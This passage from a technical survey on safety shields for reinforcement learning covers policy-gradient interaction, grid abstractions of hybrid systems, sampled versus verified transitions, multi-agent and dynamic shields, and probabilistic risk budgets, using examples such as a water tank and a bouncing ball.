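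The shield must therefore stay on after training under both rules. Under the second rule, the entries for *open* and *close* at 94 litres with the valve closed differ only by noise, so the agent might well open the valve if someone removed the shield. An effective penalty reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because training stops after finitely many steps, when some entries may still be wrong. The learner has also never been in a state outside the winning region, so it hasn't learned what to do there.

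Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action the shield chose. Krasowski and colleagues say the choice should depend on the algorithm. Recording the executed action suits off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions they did not select. On-policy methods are designed to learn from data generated by their own current policy, so recording the action the learner originally proposed should suit them better.

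### Learners that adjust probabilities directly

*Policy-gradient* methods, which include proximal policy optimization, train a network that outputs a probability for each action. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the others. Many of them are on-policy, so how the shield changes the distribution of actions affects their learning.

Suppose the network gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first action is unsafe. Masking divides the probabilities of the safe actions by their sum:

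$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b\ \text{safe}} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for every safe action } a.$$

The environment then executes the three actions with these probabilities:

| Method | First action (unsafe) | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Replacement always by the third action | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

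Masking preserves the ratio between the two safe actions, and the learner executes exactly what it samples. According to Krasowski and colleagues, random replacement encourages exploration but makes less use of what the agent has learned. A fixed replacement makes the agent try one action disproportionately often. They warn that on-policy methods may have problems when the executed actions don't follow the network's distribution.

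The mismatch disappears if the learner treats the shield as part of the environment, as in the product MDP for a post-posed shield. The network's output is then a distribution over proposals, and the learner samples its proposals from exactly that distribution. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare this view with the alternative of treating the safeguard as the last layer of the policy. They study projection and assume that the safe actions form a convex set. They prove that the optimal values are the same under both views. For one group of algorithms with random policies, the two versions even make identical updates at every step if they start from the same parameters. The reason is that both adjust the probability of the original proposal and learn the values of states from the same rewards. (They conclude that both versions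 converge to the same parameters. Strictly, this follows only if one of them converges at all, which identical updates don't establish.)

For deterministic policies the two views differ, but what Markgraf and colleagues call *action aliasing* occurs under both. For example, a valve can take any setting from 0 to 1, of which 0.3 to 0.7 are currently safe. Projection turns proposals of 0.8 and 0.9 into the same executed setting, 0.7, with the same reward and next state. Suppose the best setting is 0.5 and the policy proposes 0.9. If the shield is treated as part of the environment, the *critic*, a second network that estimates the value of each proposal, learns to assign the same value to every proposal above 0.7. Its slope at 0.9 is therefore zero, so the policy gets no signal to lower the setting. If the shield is treated as part of the policy, the critic has a slope at 0.7, but the learner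 multiplies it by the derivative of the projection, which is zero at 0.9. In both cases the policy keeps proposing 0.9 and the valve stays at 0.7 instead of moving toward 0.5.

A Q-table doesn't have this problem because it compares whole entries and needs no slope. An imperfectly trained critic may also happen to retain some slope. Markgraf and colleagues report that aliasing did more harm when the shield was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With suitable corrections, though, the policy version matched or outperformed the environment version in a range of environments.

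The usual correction is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. At 0.9 the penalty pushes the policy towards 0.7, and once the proposal is in the safe range, the true reward guides it further. Markgraf and colleagues point out that this penalty changes the goal of the optimisation. For example, a policy that adds random noise to its output will sometimes leave the safe range and be penalised, so the penalty can push its average setting further inside the range than the reward alone would.

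Rescaling avoids aliasing in this example. Krasowski and colleagues propose a mask for continuous actions that maps the full range onto the safe one, so 0.8 becomes 0.62, 0.9 becomes 0.66, and different proposals always have different effects. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, as they do here. If the real safe range has a different centre from the full range, the mask has to leave out part of the safe range.

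### The best shielded policy and the best safe policy

Let $V_{\text{shield}}$ be the highest expected return the shield permits, $V_{\text{safe}}$ the highest return of any policy that never breaks the rule in the real environment, and $V_{\text{free}}$ the highest return without any rule. Since the shield permits only safe policies,

$$V_{\text{shield}} \le V_{\text{safe}} \le V_{\text{free}}.$$

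The second gap is the price of the rule itself, and the first is the price of the abstraction.

The first gap is zero if the abstraction is exact for safety. A sufficient condition is that, for every action and every pair $(s,g)$ that could occur with or without the shield, the environment can produce from $s$ every next label the abstraction allows. The argument for minimal interference then applies to the real environment. Every policy that takes a blocked action risks a violation, so the shield excludes no safe policy. The abstraction with one-litre labels is exact for the tank in whole litres, and the learner there converges to the best policy that never breaks the rule.

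The condition compares the abstraction with the full environment state, including features that the shield doesn't read. In the earlier tank example, where the inflow is stronger at night, the abstraction allows for the night's inflow even at noon. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve at 95 litres at noon, although a policy that reads the clock could do so safely.

A learner may still reach the optimal policy when the abstraction is inexact. If the optimal policy keeps the level near 50 litres, it never needs the actions that the shield with five-litre bands blocks. The shield with 20-litre bands forces the level to swing widely, so the learner converges to the best policy with such swings, and more training won't improve on it.

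Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove an optimality theorem for shields that allow a stated risk. They look for the policy with the highest discounted reward among all policies that reach an unsafe state with probability at most $p$. For each state $s$, they compute $\beta(s)$, the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. The shield adds a number $b$ to each state, a risk budget that must be at least $\beta(s)$. When the agent acts, it divides the budget among the possible next states such that

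$$\sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,b(s') \le b, \qquad b(s') \ge \beta(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The agent may also choose between actions at random, in which case the first condition applies to the average.

This budget solves the problem of accumulating risk in the earlier example, where taking the risky action once carried the whole permitted risk of 0.1. A bad state always needs a budget of 1. If the agent starts with $b = 0.1$ and takes the risky action, the condition becomes $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9\,b' \le 0.1$, so $b' = 0$ and the agent must take the harmless action from then on. With a budget of 0.19, it could take the risky action twice.

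The theorem has three parts. The shielded MDP always has an optimal policy that needs no memory beyond the state and the budget. If $\beta$ is exact, this policy solves the original problem, so no policy with a risk of at most $p$ achieves a higher return, even if it uses the whole history. If the designer knows only upper bounds on $\beta$, the best shielded return approaches the true optimum as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below $p$.

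Hamel-De le Court and colleagues remark that their shield is almost the same as that of Alshiekh and colleagues if the agent must be safe with probability 1. In this case $p = 0$ and the budget is always 0, so the agent may take an action only if every possible next state has $\beta(s') = 0$, which means the agent can still avoid all unsafe states with certainty. The best shielded policy is then the best safe policy, by the second part of the theorem. The original paper lacks this optimality result. The result requires the designer to know exactly which safety-relevant transitions are possible, while the original shield needs only an abstraction that omits none of them. The theorem also doesn't prove that a learner reaches the optimum. For $p > 0$ the state contains a real number, so the product is infinite and the Q-learning theorem doesn't apply. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained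 their agents with proximal policy optimization.

The third part of the theorem does not hold for absolute safety, because no policy has a risk below 0. A nearly exact abstraction may therefore lead to a policy that is far from optimal. If the abstraction wrongly includes a gust of wind that could blow a drone into a building, the shield blocks the route past that building. The drone then takes a detour on every flight, however small the error in the model.

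## Continuous systems divided into finitely many cells

The tank's abstraction rounds a continuous water level down to whole litres, and interval arithmetic is enough to work out which readings can follow each one. Transitions are harder to find in most physical systems, because several continuous quantities influence one another. Brorholt and colleagues apply the same construction to *hybrid systems*, whose state follows differential equations most of the time but can also jump to a new value. Their running example is a ball whose height and velocity change smoothly in the air, and whose velocity changes sign when it bounces off the ground.

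### From a grid to a game

A state is now a point in a bounded region of $k$-dimensional space, with $k = 1$ for the water level and $k = 2$ for the ball. The designer chooses a width $\gamma$, the *granularity*, and cuts each axis into half-open intervals $[i\gamma, (i+1)\gamma)$. A *cell* is a product of $k$ such intervals, so every state $s$ lies in exactly one cell, written $[s]$. The map from $s$ to $[s]$ is the observer function, and the cells are the labels.

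A cell $C'$ can follow a cell $C$ under action $a$ if any point of $C$ can reach any point of $C'$ in one step:

$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \quad\text{exactly when}\quad T(s,a)(s') > 0 \;\text{ for some } s \text{ in } C \text{ and some } s' \text{ in } C',$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the probability density of the next state. As in the finite case, the size of the probability makes no difference. Let $\varphi$ be the set of safe states. The safe cells are the largest set $W$ that satisfies

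$$W = \{C \mid C \subseteq \varphi\} \,\cap\, \{C \mid \exists a\; \forall C':\; C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in W\}.$$

Such a set is a *greatest fixed point*, and the passes that removed the lost states from the tank's game compute it here too. The agent moves first, as in the drone game. A cell that lies only partly inside $\varphi$ counts as unsafe from the start. In each safe cell, the shield allows the actions that lead only to safe cells:

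$$\nu(C) = \{a \mid \forall C':\; C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in W\}.$$

If the rule needs memory, as the wear rule does, the state of its automaton becomes one more coordinate, with finitely many values.

### Why safety carries over to the real system

Brorholt and colleagues prove that if $\nu$ is a safe strategy on the cells, then the strategy $\sigma(s) = \nu([s])$, which looks up the cell of the current state, is safe on the real system. If a real run $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ follows $\sigma$ and starts in a safe cell, then the game includes a transition from $[s_i]$ to $[s_{i+1}]$ for each step, because the real system can move from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$. The sequence of cells is therefore a play that follows $\nu$, so it never leaves the safe cells, which contain only safe states.

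The converse is false. A tank with 25-litre bands has no safe strategy on its cells, although the real tank has one.

The theorem covers only the moments when the agent decides. This is enough for the tank, because the level moves in only one direction between two readings, so it can't leave the safe range and return. But a fast car could be in front of a thin barrier at one decision and behind it at the next. To rule this out, the model has to record the collision, for example by moving to an error state that it never leaves.

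### The tank in two-litre cells

With cells 2 litres wide, the lowest cell covers levels from 0 to just under 2 litres and counts as dry. The tank loses at most 1 litre per second while the valve is closed, but even that can take it into the next cell down, for example from 6.5 litres to 5.5. The game therefore has to allow a drop of one cell per closed second. The level may fall three cells in three closed seconds and must still end above the lowest cell, so the agent may close the valve only in the fifth cell or higher, at 8 litres or more. With one-litre cells, the limit was 4 litres.

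Suppose the tank holds 7 litres and the agent wants to close the valve. In the game, the level may fall from the cell [6, 8) to [4, 6), then [2, 4), then [0, 2). Each step is possible for some tank, but no tank can take all three in a row, because it would have to lose more than 4 litres in three seconds. The game records only the cell after each step, not the position within it, so the opponent may continue from the worst point of the new cell.

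The upper limit stays where it was:

| Width of a cell | Agent may switch from open to closed | Agent may switch from closed to open |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 litres | from 3.1 litres | below 94 litres |
| 0.5 litres | from 3.5 litres | below 94 litres |
| 1 litre | from 4 litres | below 94 litres |
| 2 litres | from 8 litres | below 94 litres |

An open valve can add 2 litres per second, and the largest cells in the table are also 2 litres wide, so rounding to whole cells does not increase the rise. With a perfect gauge, the agent could close the valve at any level above 3 litres. Reducing the cell width from 2 litres to 1 removes most of the needless interference, and further refinement gains less than a litre.

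### Finding the transitions

For the bouncing ball, the agent decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit the ball. A hit drives the ball downwards, but only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce multiplies the speed by a random factor between 0.85 and 0.97. The ball must never come to rest, which in the model means having a height of at most 1 centimetre and a speed of at most 1 metre per second.

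A cell $C'$ can follow $C$ if any of the infinitely many combinations of height and velocity in $C$, perhaps with some bounce on the way, puts the ball in $C'$ after 0.1 seconds. For the ball, this condition is a formula with polynomials over the real numbers. An algorithm can decide whether it holds, but may take doubly exponential time. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the problem becomes undecidable if the equations contain trigonometric functions, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the ball's grid has 3.6 million cells, and a program has to find the successors of each cell for both actions.

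One solution is to *over-approximate* the set of successors. JuliaReach, a reachability analysis program, takes a set of starting states and computes a set that contains every possible successor and perhaps some impossible ones. The covering condition permits the impossible ones, so the theorem still applies, but they may make the shield stricter or leave no shield at all.

Brorholt and colleagues propose sampling instead. They place $n$ evenly spaced points along each of a cell's $k$ dimensions, $n^k$ in total, and simulate one period from each point. A cell counts as reachable only if some simulation ends in it. They handle a random quantity by sampling it as an additional dimension or by using its worst case, such as the greatest loss of speed at a bounce. Sampling *under-approximates* the set of transitions, because every transition it finds is real but it may miss others. A missing transition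 violates the covering condition, so the shield loses its guarantee.

The results for the ball include the following:

| Cell width $\gamma$ | Method | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | sampling, $n = 2$ | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | sampling, $n = 4$ | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | sampling, $n = 4$ | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | sampling, $n = 16$ | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run found |
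| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | starting state counted as lost |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 05 min | safe by construction |

At the same cell width, sampling with four points per dimension was about 130 times faster than the JuliaReach run that produced a shield. With $\gamma = 0.02$, JuliaReach could not prove that a safe strategy exists. The comparison favours JuliaReach, because the ball's motion in the air is linear and such programs have more difficulty with nonlinear systems. The two shields largely agreed, but JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious.

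### What the sampled shields can claim

To test a sampled shield, Brorholt and colleagues ran an agent with random actions under it for a million episodes. If no violation occurred, they computed a 99% confidence interval for the probability that an episode is safe. For the ball, they report an interval from 99.9999% to 100%. With $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the Clopper–Pearson formula given earlier yields a maximum risk of 5.3 in a million and therefore a lower end of 99.9995%, as they report for their other models. A lower end of 99.9999% would require about five million episodes, so the figure for the ball may be an error.

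If an episode lasts 120 seconds, as in the ball's learning task, a year of continuous operation contains 262,800 episodes. A bound of 5.3 in a million per episode is then compatible with an average of 1.4 failures a year. The bound also applies only to the agent that produced the data. A learner whose reward draws it towards a missing transition could encounter that transition much more often than a random agent does.

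Brorholt and colleagues separately drew 100 million random states of the ball and counted how often the next state was in a cell that sampling had listed. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, this happened more than 99% of the time. A 120-second episode contains 1,200 decisions, so 99% accuracy would mean about a dozen unlisted steps per episode if the ball visited states as evenly as the test did. The shields still worked, probably because an unlisted successor is usually next to a listed one and just as safe. Brorholt and colleagues similarly argue that a game on cells is often robust to small errors.

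Their voltage converter, a circuit that has to keep its output within half a volt of 15 volts, shows how sampling can conceal a problem. On the coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield with no violations in testing. Sampling three or four points revealed more transitions, and the solver then found no winning strategy from the starting state. The first shield existed only because its game was missing transitions. Testing can't show whether these transitions mattered only on the coarse grid, like the tank's fall from 7 litres to below 2, or were too rare to cause a violation in the test. On finer grids, all the sampled versions had a winning strategy.

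*Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions* (2025) uses both an *over-approximation* and an *under-approximation*, derived from bounds learned from data about the system. The under-approximation contains only cells that lie entirely within the lower estimate of what is reachable.

### How the number of cells grows

If each of $k$ quantities has a range of length $R$, the grid has $(R/\gamma)^k$ cells. Halving the cell width $\gamma$ doubles the number of cells for the tank's level, quadruples it for the ball and multiplies it by 32 for a system with five quantities. The number of sample points per cell also grows exponentially with the number of quantities. With four points per dimension, each pair of cell and action takes 16 simulations for the ball and 1,024 for the system with five quantities.

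Könighofer and colleagues write that current shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. With 100 intervals per quantity, four quantities give 100 million cells and five give 10 billion, so a uniform grid reaches the limit of current methods at about five quantities. Brorholt and colleagues tested an industrial oil pump with a rule much like the tank's. Once switched off, the pump must stay off for two seconds. It had the most dimensions of their models, and its longest computation took 5 hours 23 minutes with 1.1 million cells.

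### Changing the coordinates

A grid often needs many cells only because its lines run at an angle to the system's motion. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a point that circles the origin at a constant distance, and a disc-shaped obstacle in the centre. A point outside the disc never hits it. On a square grid with cells one unit wide, however, each pass of the synthesis removes every cell containing a point that moves to an unsafe cell, until no safe cell remains. If the coordinates are the angle and the distance from the centre, the distance never changes, so no cell outside the obstacle leads into it and the first pass removes nothing.

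Let $h$ be the function that computes the new coordinates. To find the successors of a cell in the new grid, a program converts its points back to the original coordinates, applies the original dynamics and converts the results:

$$\delta_{\text{new}}(t,a) = h\bigl(\delta(h^{-1}(t),\,a)\bigr).$$

Here $\delta(X,a)$ is the set of possible successors of the states in $X$, and $h^{-1}(t)$ is the set of original states whose new coordinates are $t$. At runtime, the shield looks up the cell $[h(s)]$ instead of $[s]$. Applying $h$ and then the grid is another observer function, so the earlier proof applies.

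Brorholt and colleagues state their safety theorem for every function $h$, but this seems too general. They initially count a cell as safe if each of its points is the image of some safe state. If $h$ maps a safe state and an unsafe one to the same point, the cell can count as safe even though it also represents the unsafe state. A cell should count as safe only if all the original states it represents are safe. The problem can't arise if $h$ maps different states to different points, and they recommend such functions anyway because merging states makes the transitions less precise.

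For the bouncing ball, they replace the height $p$ with the mechanical energy

$$E = mgp + \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2,$$

where $m$ is the mass and $g$ the gravitational acceleration. The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air and changes only at a bounce or a hit. The velocity $v$ remains as the second coordinate. Energy and height together would not work, because they leave open whether the ball is rising or falling, and a grid on these two coordinates had no safe cells.

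The new grid has 650 cells instead of 520,000, and its shield took 1.3 seconds to compute. Brorholt and colleagues compare this with 19 minutes for the earlier method, but that time is for the 2023 grid with 3.6 million cells, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of going from 520,000 cells to 650. They report times for both grids for a simulated satellite among several obstacles. Using angle and distance reduced that grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computation time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The new shield was also more precise, because the square grid had marked a wide area around the central obstacle as unsafe.

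Some systems, such as a cart that balances a pole, have no obvious constant quantity. With the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$ as coordinates, a grid of 20 by 20 cells had no safe cells. Brorholt and colleagues stopped the algorithm after three passes, when the safe area still had roughly the right shape, and fitted a cubic curve $c(\theta)$ through its middle. When they replaced $\omega$ with $\omega - c(\theta)$, a grid of 400 cells was enough. Three passes guarantee safety for only three steps, but this does no harm because they used the result only to choose the coordinates and then solved the new game completely.

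A change of coordinates preserves the safety guarantee if the transitions are exact or over-approximated. These experiments used sampling, so their shields have no such guarantee. The new shield may also allow different actions from the old one. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grids so that the pictures of the two shields looked similar, but each shield allowed some actions that the other blocked.

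### Storing the shield

A shield that stores a list of allowed actions for every cell may be too large for a small controller. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that computes shields by sampling and then compresses them. The program is part of Uppaal, a set of tools for modelling timed and hybrid systems. It merges neighbouring cells with identical lists into larger rectangles and stores these as a decision tree, with questions such as "is the velocity below 3?". The earlier table for the tank's shield is compact in the same way, since its eight rows cover all 585 combinations of level and valve state.

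For the ball, Uppaal Coshy used 1,300 intervals for the velocity, 550 for the height and two values for whether the ball had stopped, which makes 1,430,000 cells. Compression reduced these to 2,972 rectangles in 53 seconds. A small version of the water tank went from 168 cells to 24 rectangles. The compressed shield allows exactly the same actions in every state, so it keeps whatever guarantee the original had. Compression saves memory but doesn't shorten synthesis, because the program has to solve the full game first. Computing the ball's shield took 218 seconds before the 53 seconds of compression.

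Uppaal Coshy handles randomness less thoroughly than the 2023 method. It can't reliably detect which parts of a model are random, so it repeats each simulation $m$ times, sampling the random outcomes each time. Suppose the level of a tank with an open valve rises by 2 litres in one second out of a thousand. Twenty simulations from one point would all miss this rise with a probability of $0.999^{20}$, or 98%. The 2023 method would include it if the designer supplied it as the worst case.

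Two of the program's settings can also remove transitions that matter. One is the choice of variables for the grid. A variable left out keeps its initial value in every simulation, which can repeat the earlier error of using the tank's daytime inflow at night. The other determines how the program treats states outside the grid. The ball's grid ends at 13 metres per second, but a hit can make the ball faster. Declaring everything outside the grid safe creates a state much like the paradise state, except that the real ball can reach it. Declaring everything outside unsafe avoids this problem, and the shield then forbids hitting a ball that is already fast. By default, the program reports an error.

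### Dividing the problem among several agents

A single shield for several agents needs the variables of all of them. In a column of ten cars, these are ten velocities and nine distances, and every distance must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, compute a separate shield for each car that uses only that car's velocity, the velocity of the car in front and the distance between them.

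For most of the cars, no such shield exists if the car is considered alone. A car can't prevent the one behind from hitting it, and after a crash it stands still and can no longer control its distance to the car in front. Each car's shield therefore relies on the assumption that the car behind won't hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no assumption. That shield guarantees the assumption for the next car forward, whose shield does the same for the car ahead of it, and so on to the front of the column.

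The order matters because circular promises prove nothing by themselves. If two drivers each promise to obey the rule as long as the other does, both can break it at the same moment without breaking their promises.

For three cars, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a joint shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate ones took 3 seconds. With the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine controlled cars in a column of ten could use copies of it. The method keeps the absolute guarantee for the finite model, and the cars don't need to communicate while driving. However, it may forbid combinations of actions that are safe only if the cars coordinate, and the designer has to find suitable promises by hand.

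*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for an order. In its smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the result is unsafe only if both choose 1. If neither knows what the other will do, both must always choose 0, even if the team would earn the most reward when the first agent chooses 1. Once the second agent promises to choose 0, the first may choose 1.

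Such a set of promises is a *contract*. The algorithm checks all promises in a contract together, using a fixed-point computation. It looks for a list of actions for each agent such that every combination from the lists keeps every promise. Promises can safely depend on each other, because none counts as proved until all of them are. The learner can switch between contracts that have passed this check to look for the one with the highest reward. Adalat and colleagues assume a finite abstraction that is exact for the safety problem, so for continuous systems their method starts only after the grid and its transitions exist.

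### Rules about numbers without a grid

Some rules compare numbers directly, and for these a grid may be unnecessary. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extend LTL with statements such as $y \le x$ about integers or real numbers. In their running example, the environment chooses an integer $x$ at each step and the agent answers with an integer $y$, under the rule

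$$\mathsf{G}\bigl((x < 10) \to \mathsf{X}(y > 9)\bigr) \,\land\, \mathsf{G}\bigl((x \ge 10) \to (y \le x)\bigr).$$

There are infinitely many values of $x$, but they differ only in which combinations of truth values the agent can give the statements $y > 9$ and $y \le x$. If $x$ is 10 or more, the agent can satisfy either one or both, but must satisfy at least one. If $x$ is 9, it must satisfy exactly one. If $x$ is 8 or less, it can satisfy either one or neither, but not both. Replacing the integers with these three classes gives an ordinary LTL formula that standard algorithms can solve.

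Unlike a grid, this translation, called *Boolean abstraction*, guarantees that the new formula has a winning strategy, and therefore a shield, exactly when the original does. When the shield runs, it converts the strategy's Boolean output back into a number. If the environment chooses 5 and then 10, the agent's next number must be above 9 and at most 10, so the shield replaces a proposed 11 with 10.

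In the logic as Rodríguez and colleagues define it, each numerical statement can only refer to values from a single step. This matters for physical systems because a rule such as "the level rises by at most 2 litres per second" compares two steps, so it can't be translated directly. A designer could write that a level below 50 litres is followed by one below 52, and do the same for every other threshold, but those thresholds would form a grid again.

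Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a simpler approach, in which a solver searches for an acceptable number whenever the agent proposes a bad one, does not ensure that an acceptable action will exist at later steps. For example, opening the tank's valve at 97 litres satisfies the rule now but does not ensure that there will be an acceptable action later. They also list the time needed to compute a safe replacement as an open problem, since a controller may have only a fraction of a second. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) looks for explanations of why no shield can enforce some rules in this logic.

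## When the abstraction is wrong, incomplete or unavailable

A shield's guarantee is void if the environment can do something the abstraction excludes. After the first excluded reading, the game stays in the paradise state, so the shield permits every action from then on.

### A leak in the tank

Suppose a seam splits and the tank loses an extra half litre per second. The valve has been closed for some time, the tank holds 50.2 litres and the gauge reads 50. In the next second the household draws a full litre, so the level falls to 48.7 and the gauge reads 48. Both valve settings now lead to the paradise state, because the abstraction allows only 49 or 50 after a reading of 50 with the valve closed. The shield will never block an action again.

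At that moment the tank is almost half full and nothing has gone wrong. But a learner early in its training may choose almost at random. If it opens or closes the valve with equal probability every second, it will break the wear rule within seconds. The tank will also lose a quarter of a litre per second on average, assuming the average inflow and outflow are in the middle of their ranges, and will run dry after a little over three minutes.

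The leak can also go undetected until the rule is broken. Suppose the tank holds exactly 4 litres, the agent closes the valve, as the shield allows, and the household draws half a litre per second. With the leak, the tank loses 1 litre per second, the most the abstraction allows. The readings are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and at 1 the shield opens the valve. If the inflow is now at its minimum of 1 litre per second and the household draws a full litre, the leak lowers the level to half a litre, which reads as 0. That reading breaks the rule and is also the first one the abstraction excludes, so an alarm on the paradise state would sound only at the moment of the breach.

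In the first case an alarm would have helped. The paradise state has to count as won when solving the game, but the designer doesn't have to keep running the shield in that state. The designer could hand control to a person, or restart the abstraction at the new reading of 48 and keep the record of the valve's last settings. The restarted shield would no longer have a proof behind it, but it would still enforce the wear rule and block many bad decisions about the level.

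Correcting the abstraction doesn't restore the guarantee here. Even with the valve open, the inflow may be as low as 1 litre per second and the household may draw that much, so a leak of any size can make the level fall. An opponent can then empty the tank from every state, and the solver would find that no shield exists.

### An empty list instead of a full one

If a shield starts outside the winning region, its list of allowed actions may be empty, even if the abstraction is perfectly accurate. This happened in the earlier example, where an operator switched the shield on just after opening the valve at 95 litres and the next reading was 96.

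The designer therefore has to define a fallback. The shield can impose a fixed action such as braking, or it can allow only the safest action available, as Könighofer and colleagues suggest for probabilistic shields. Finding the safest action requires probabilities. In the tank measured in whole litres, assume that all combinations of inflow and outflow are equally likely. If the level is at 96 litres and the valve must stay open for two more seconds, the level reaches 100 only if it rises by 2 litres in each second, which has a probability of 1/16. Closing the valve at once is certain to break the wear rule, so keeping it open is the safest choice.

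They also mention lowering the safety requirements in states where no safe action exists. In such a state, an owner who would rather wear out a valve than flood a cellar could drop the rule that limits wear and close the valve. The two-player game can't be used to make this choice because it treats all violations as equally bad.

### Learning the abstraction from experience

If nobody can write the abstraction, a program may be able to learn it. Waga and colleagues tried this in 2022 by running an automata-learning algorithm alongside the reinforcement learner. After each action, this algorithm records what the environment did and whether the outcome was acceptable. For the tank, it records the inflow, the outflow and the outcome ("low", "safe" or "high").

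The algorithm, RPNI, arranges these records in a tree with one branch for each history, then merges nodes whose recorded futures don't contradict each other. Merging lets the model generalise. If the tank once overflowed after the valve opened at 99 litres, and RPNI has merged the node where this happened with one from another history, the shield will also block that action after the other history, although nobody has tried it there.

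Early in training, the few records contain few contradictions, so the original algorithm merges too many nodes and often classifies safe actions as unsafe. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two nodes only if their records share a long enough continuation. They also send every untried transition to an extra state that counts as safe. This state has the same form as the paradise state, but it collects what hasn't happened yet rather than what the abstraction excludes. The shield therefore allows everything at first, and the tank has to overflow or run dry at least once before the shield blocks anything.

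The safety theorem of Waga and colleagues, like the original one, assumes that the learned model covers the real system. The algorithm is guaranteed to produce such a model once its records include a particular set of sequences, but the shield may stop the learner from producing them. Waga and colleagues argue that safety still holds in the limit if the learner eventually tries every allowed action and the episodes are long enough, but no one can tell from the data when that point has been reached. On a small grid shared with a second robot that moves at random, the shielded learner still had an average of 5,623 training episodes with undesired behaviour, compared with 6,996 without a shield. The method also assumes that the agent's action and the environment's response together determine the result of each step.

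### Rules that change during operation

Sometimes the model is sound but the safety rule isn't known in advance. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that discovers obstacles only when they come within sensor range. Each discovery adds a condition to the rule.

The designer lists the possible conditions beforehand, each of the form "never leave this set of states". Preparing a shield for every combination of 20 conditions would mean solving about a million games. Corsi and colleagues solve only 20, one for each condition. When the robot learns which conditions apply, a program keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow.

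This intersection is not yet a shield, because conditions that are enforceable alone may not be enforceable together. In the tank with a 50-second wear rule, for example, an agent can prevent the tank from running dry by leaving the valve open forever, and from overflowing by leaving it closed forever, but it can't guarantee both. The program therefore removes every state without a common action, then every action that may lead to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. For this tank, it would remove every state. Starting from the intersection gives the same result as solving the combined game from scratch, since a state lost under one condition is also lost under all of them together. It is faster because many states have already been removed.

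A new condition may also arrive when the robot is already in a state from which the new shield can't guarantee safety. To rule this out, Corsi and colleagues treat everything the robot can't yet see as an obstacle, so the current shield can always keep the robot inside the visible area for as long as necessary. The robot switches to a new shield only when that shield's winning region contains its present state.

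This keeps the absolute guarantee, provided that the obstacles don't move and the list of conditions is complete. However, it makes the agent cautious at the edge of the visible area and requires some computing time during operation. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than solving the game again. A few seconds may be acceptable for a slow warehouse robot, but a car on a road would travel a long way in that time.

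### When no action is free of risk

The leaking tank has no winning state in the two-player game, which doesn't account for probabilities, but it could still be used with very little danger. Suppose the inflow and outflow vary at random as before and the leak takes half a litre per second. With the valve open, the level changes by −0.5, +0.5 or +1.5 litres per second, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the tank starts with 10 litres and the valve stays open, the probability that the level ever falls below 1 litre is less than one in ten billion.

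Könighofer and colleagues give sensors and actuators as typical examples of components that rarely fail but whose failure may be catastrophic. A model that omits failures is too optimistic, while one that lets an opponent cause a failure at every step leaves the agent unable to do anything useful. A probabilistic shield falls between the two by assigning failures a probability.

Its risk threshold brings back the problem of accumulating risk. In the earlier four-step example, the risky action fails with probability 0.1 each time, and the total risk must not exceed 0.1:

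| Risky actions in four steps | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 27.1% |
| 4 | 34.4% |

Könighofer and colleagues discuss three ways a shield could treat the risky action at the second step. It could judge the action by the best possible future and allow it, allow it only if the agent has not taken the risk before, or forbid it altogether. Forbidding it works in this example, but in general this approach tends to block every action, even where safe policies exist. Restricting the agent according to its past keeps it within the bound, but such policies are hard to compute and penalise the agent for risks that turned out well. Könighofer and colleagues therefore judge each action by the best possible future, although the agent may then exceed the bound more than threefold.

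### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

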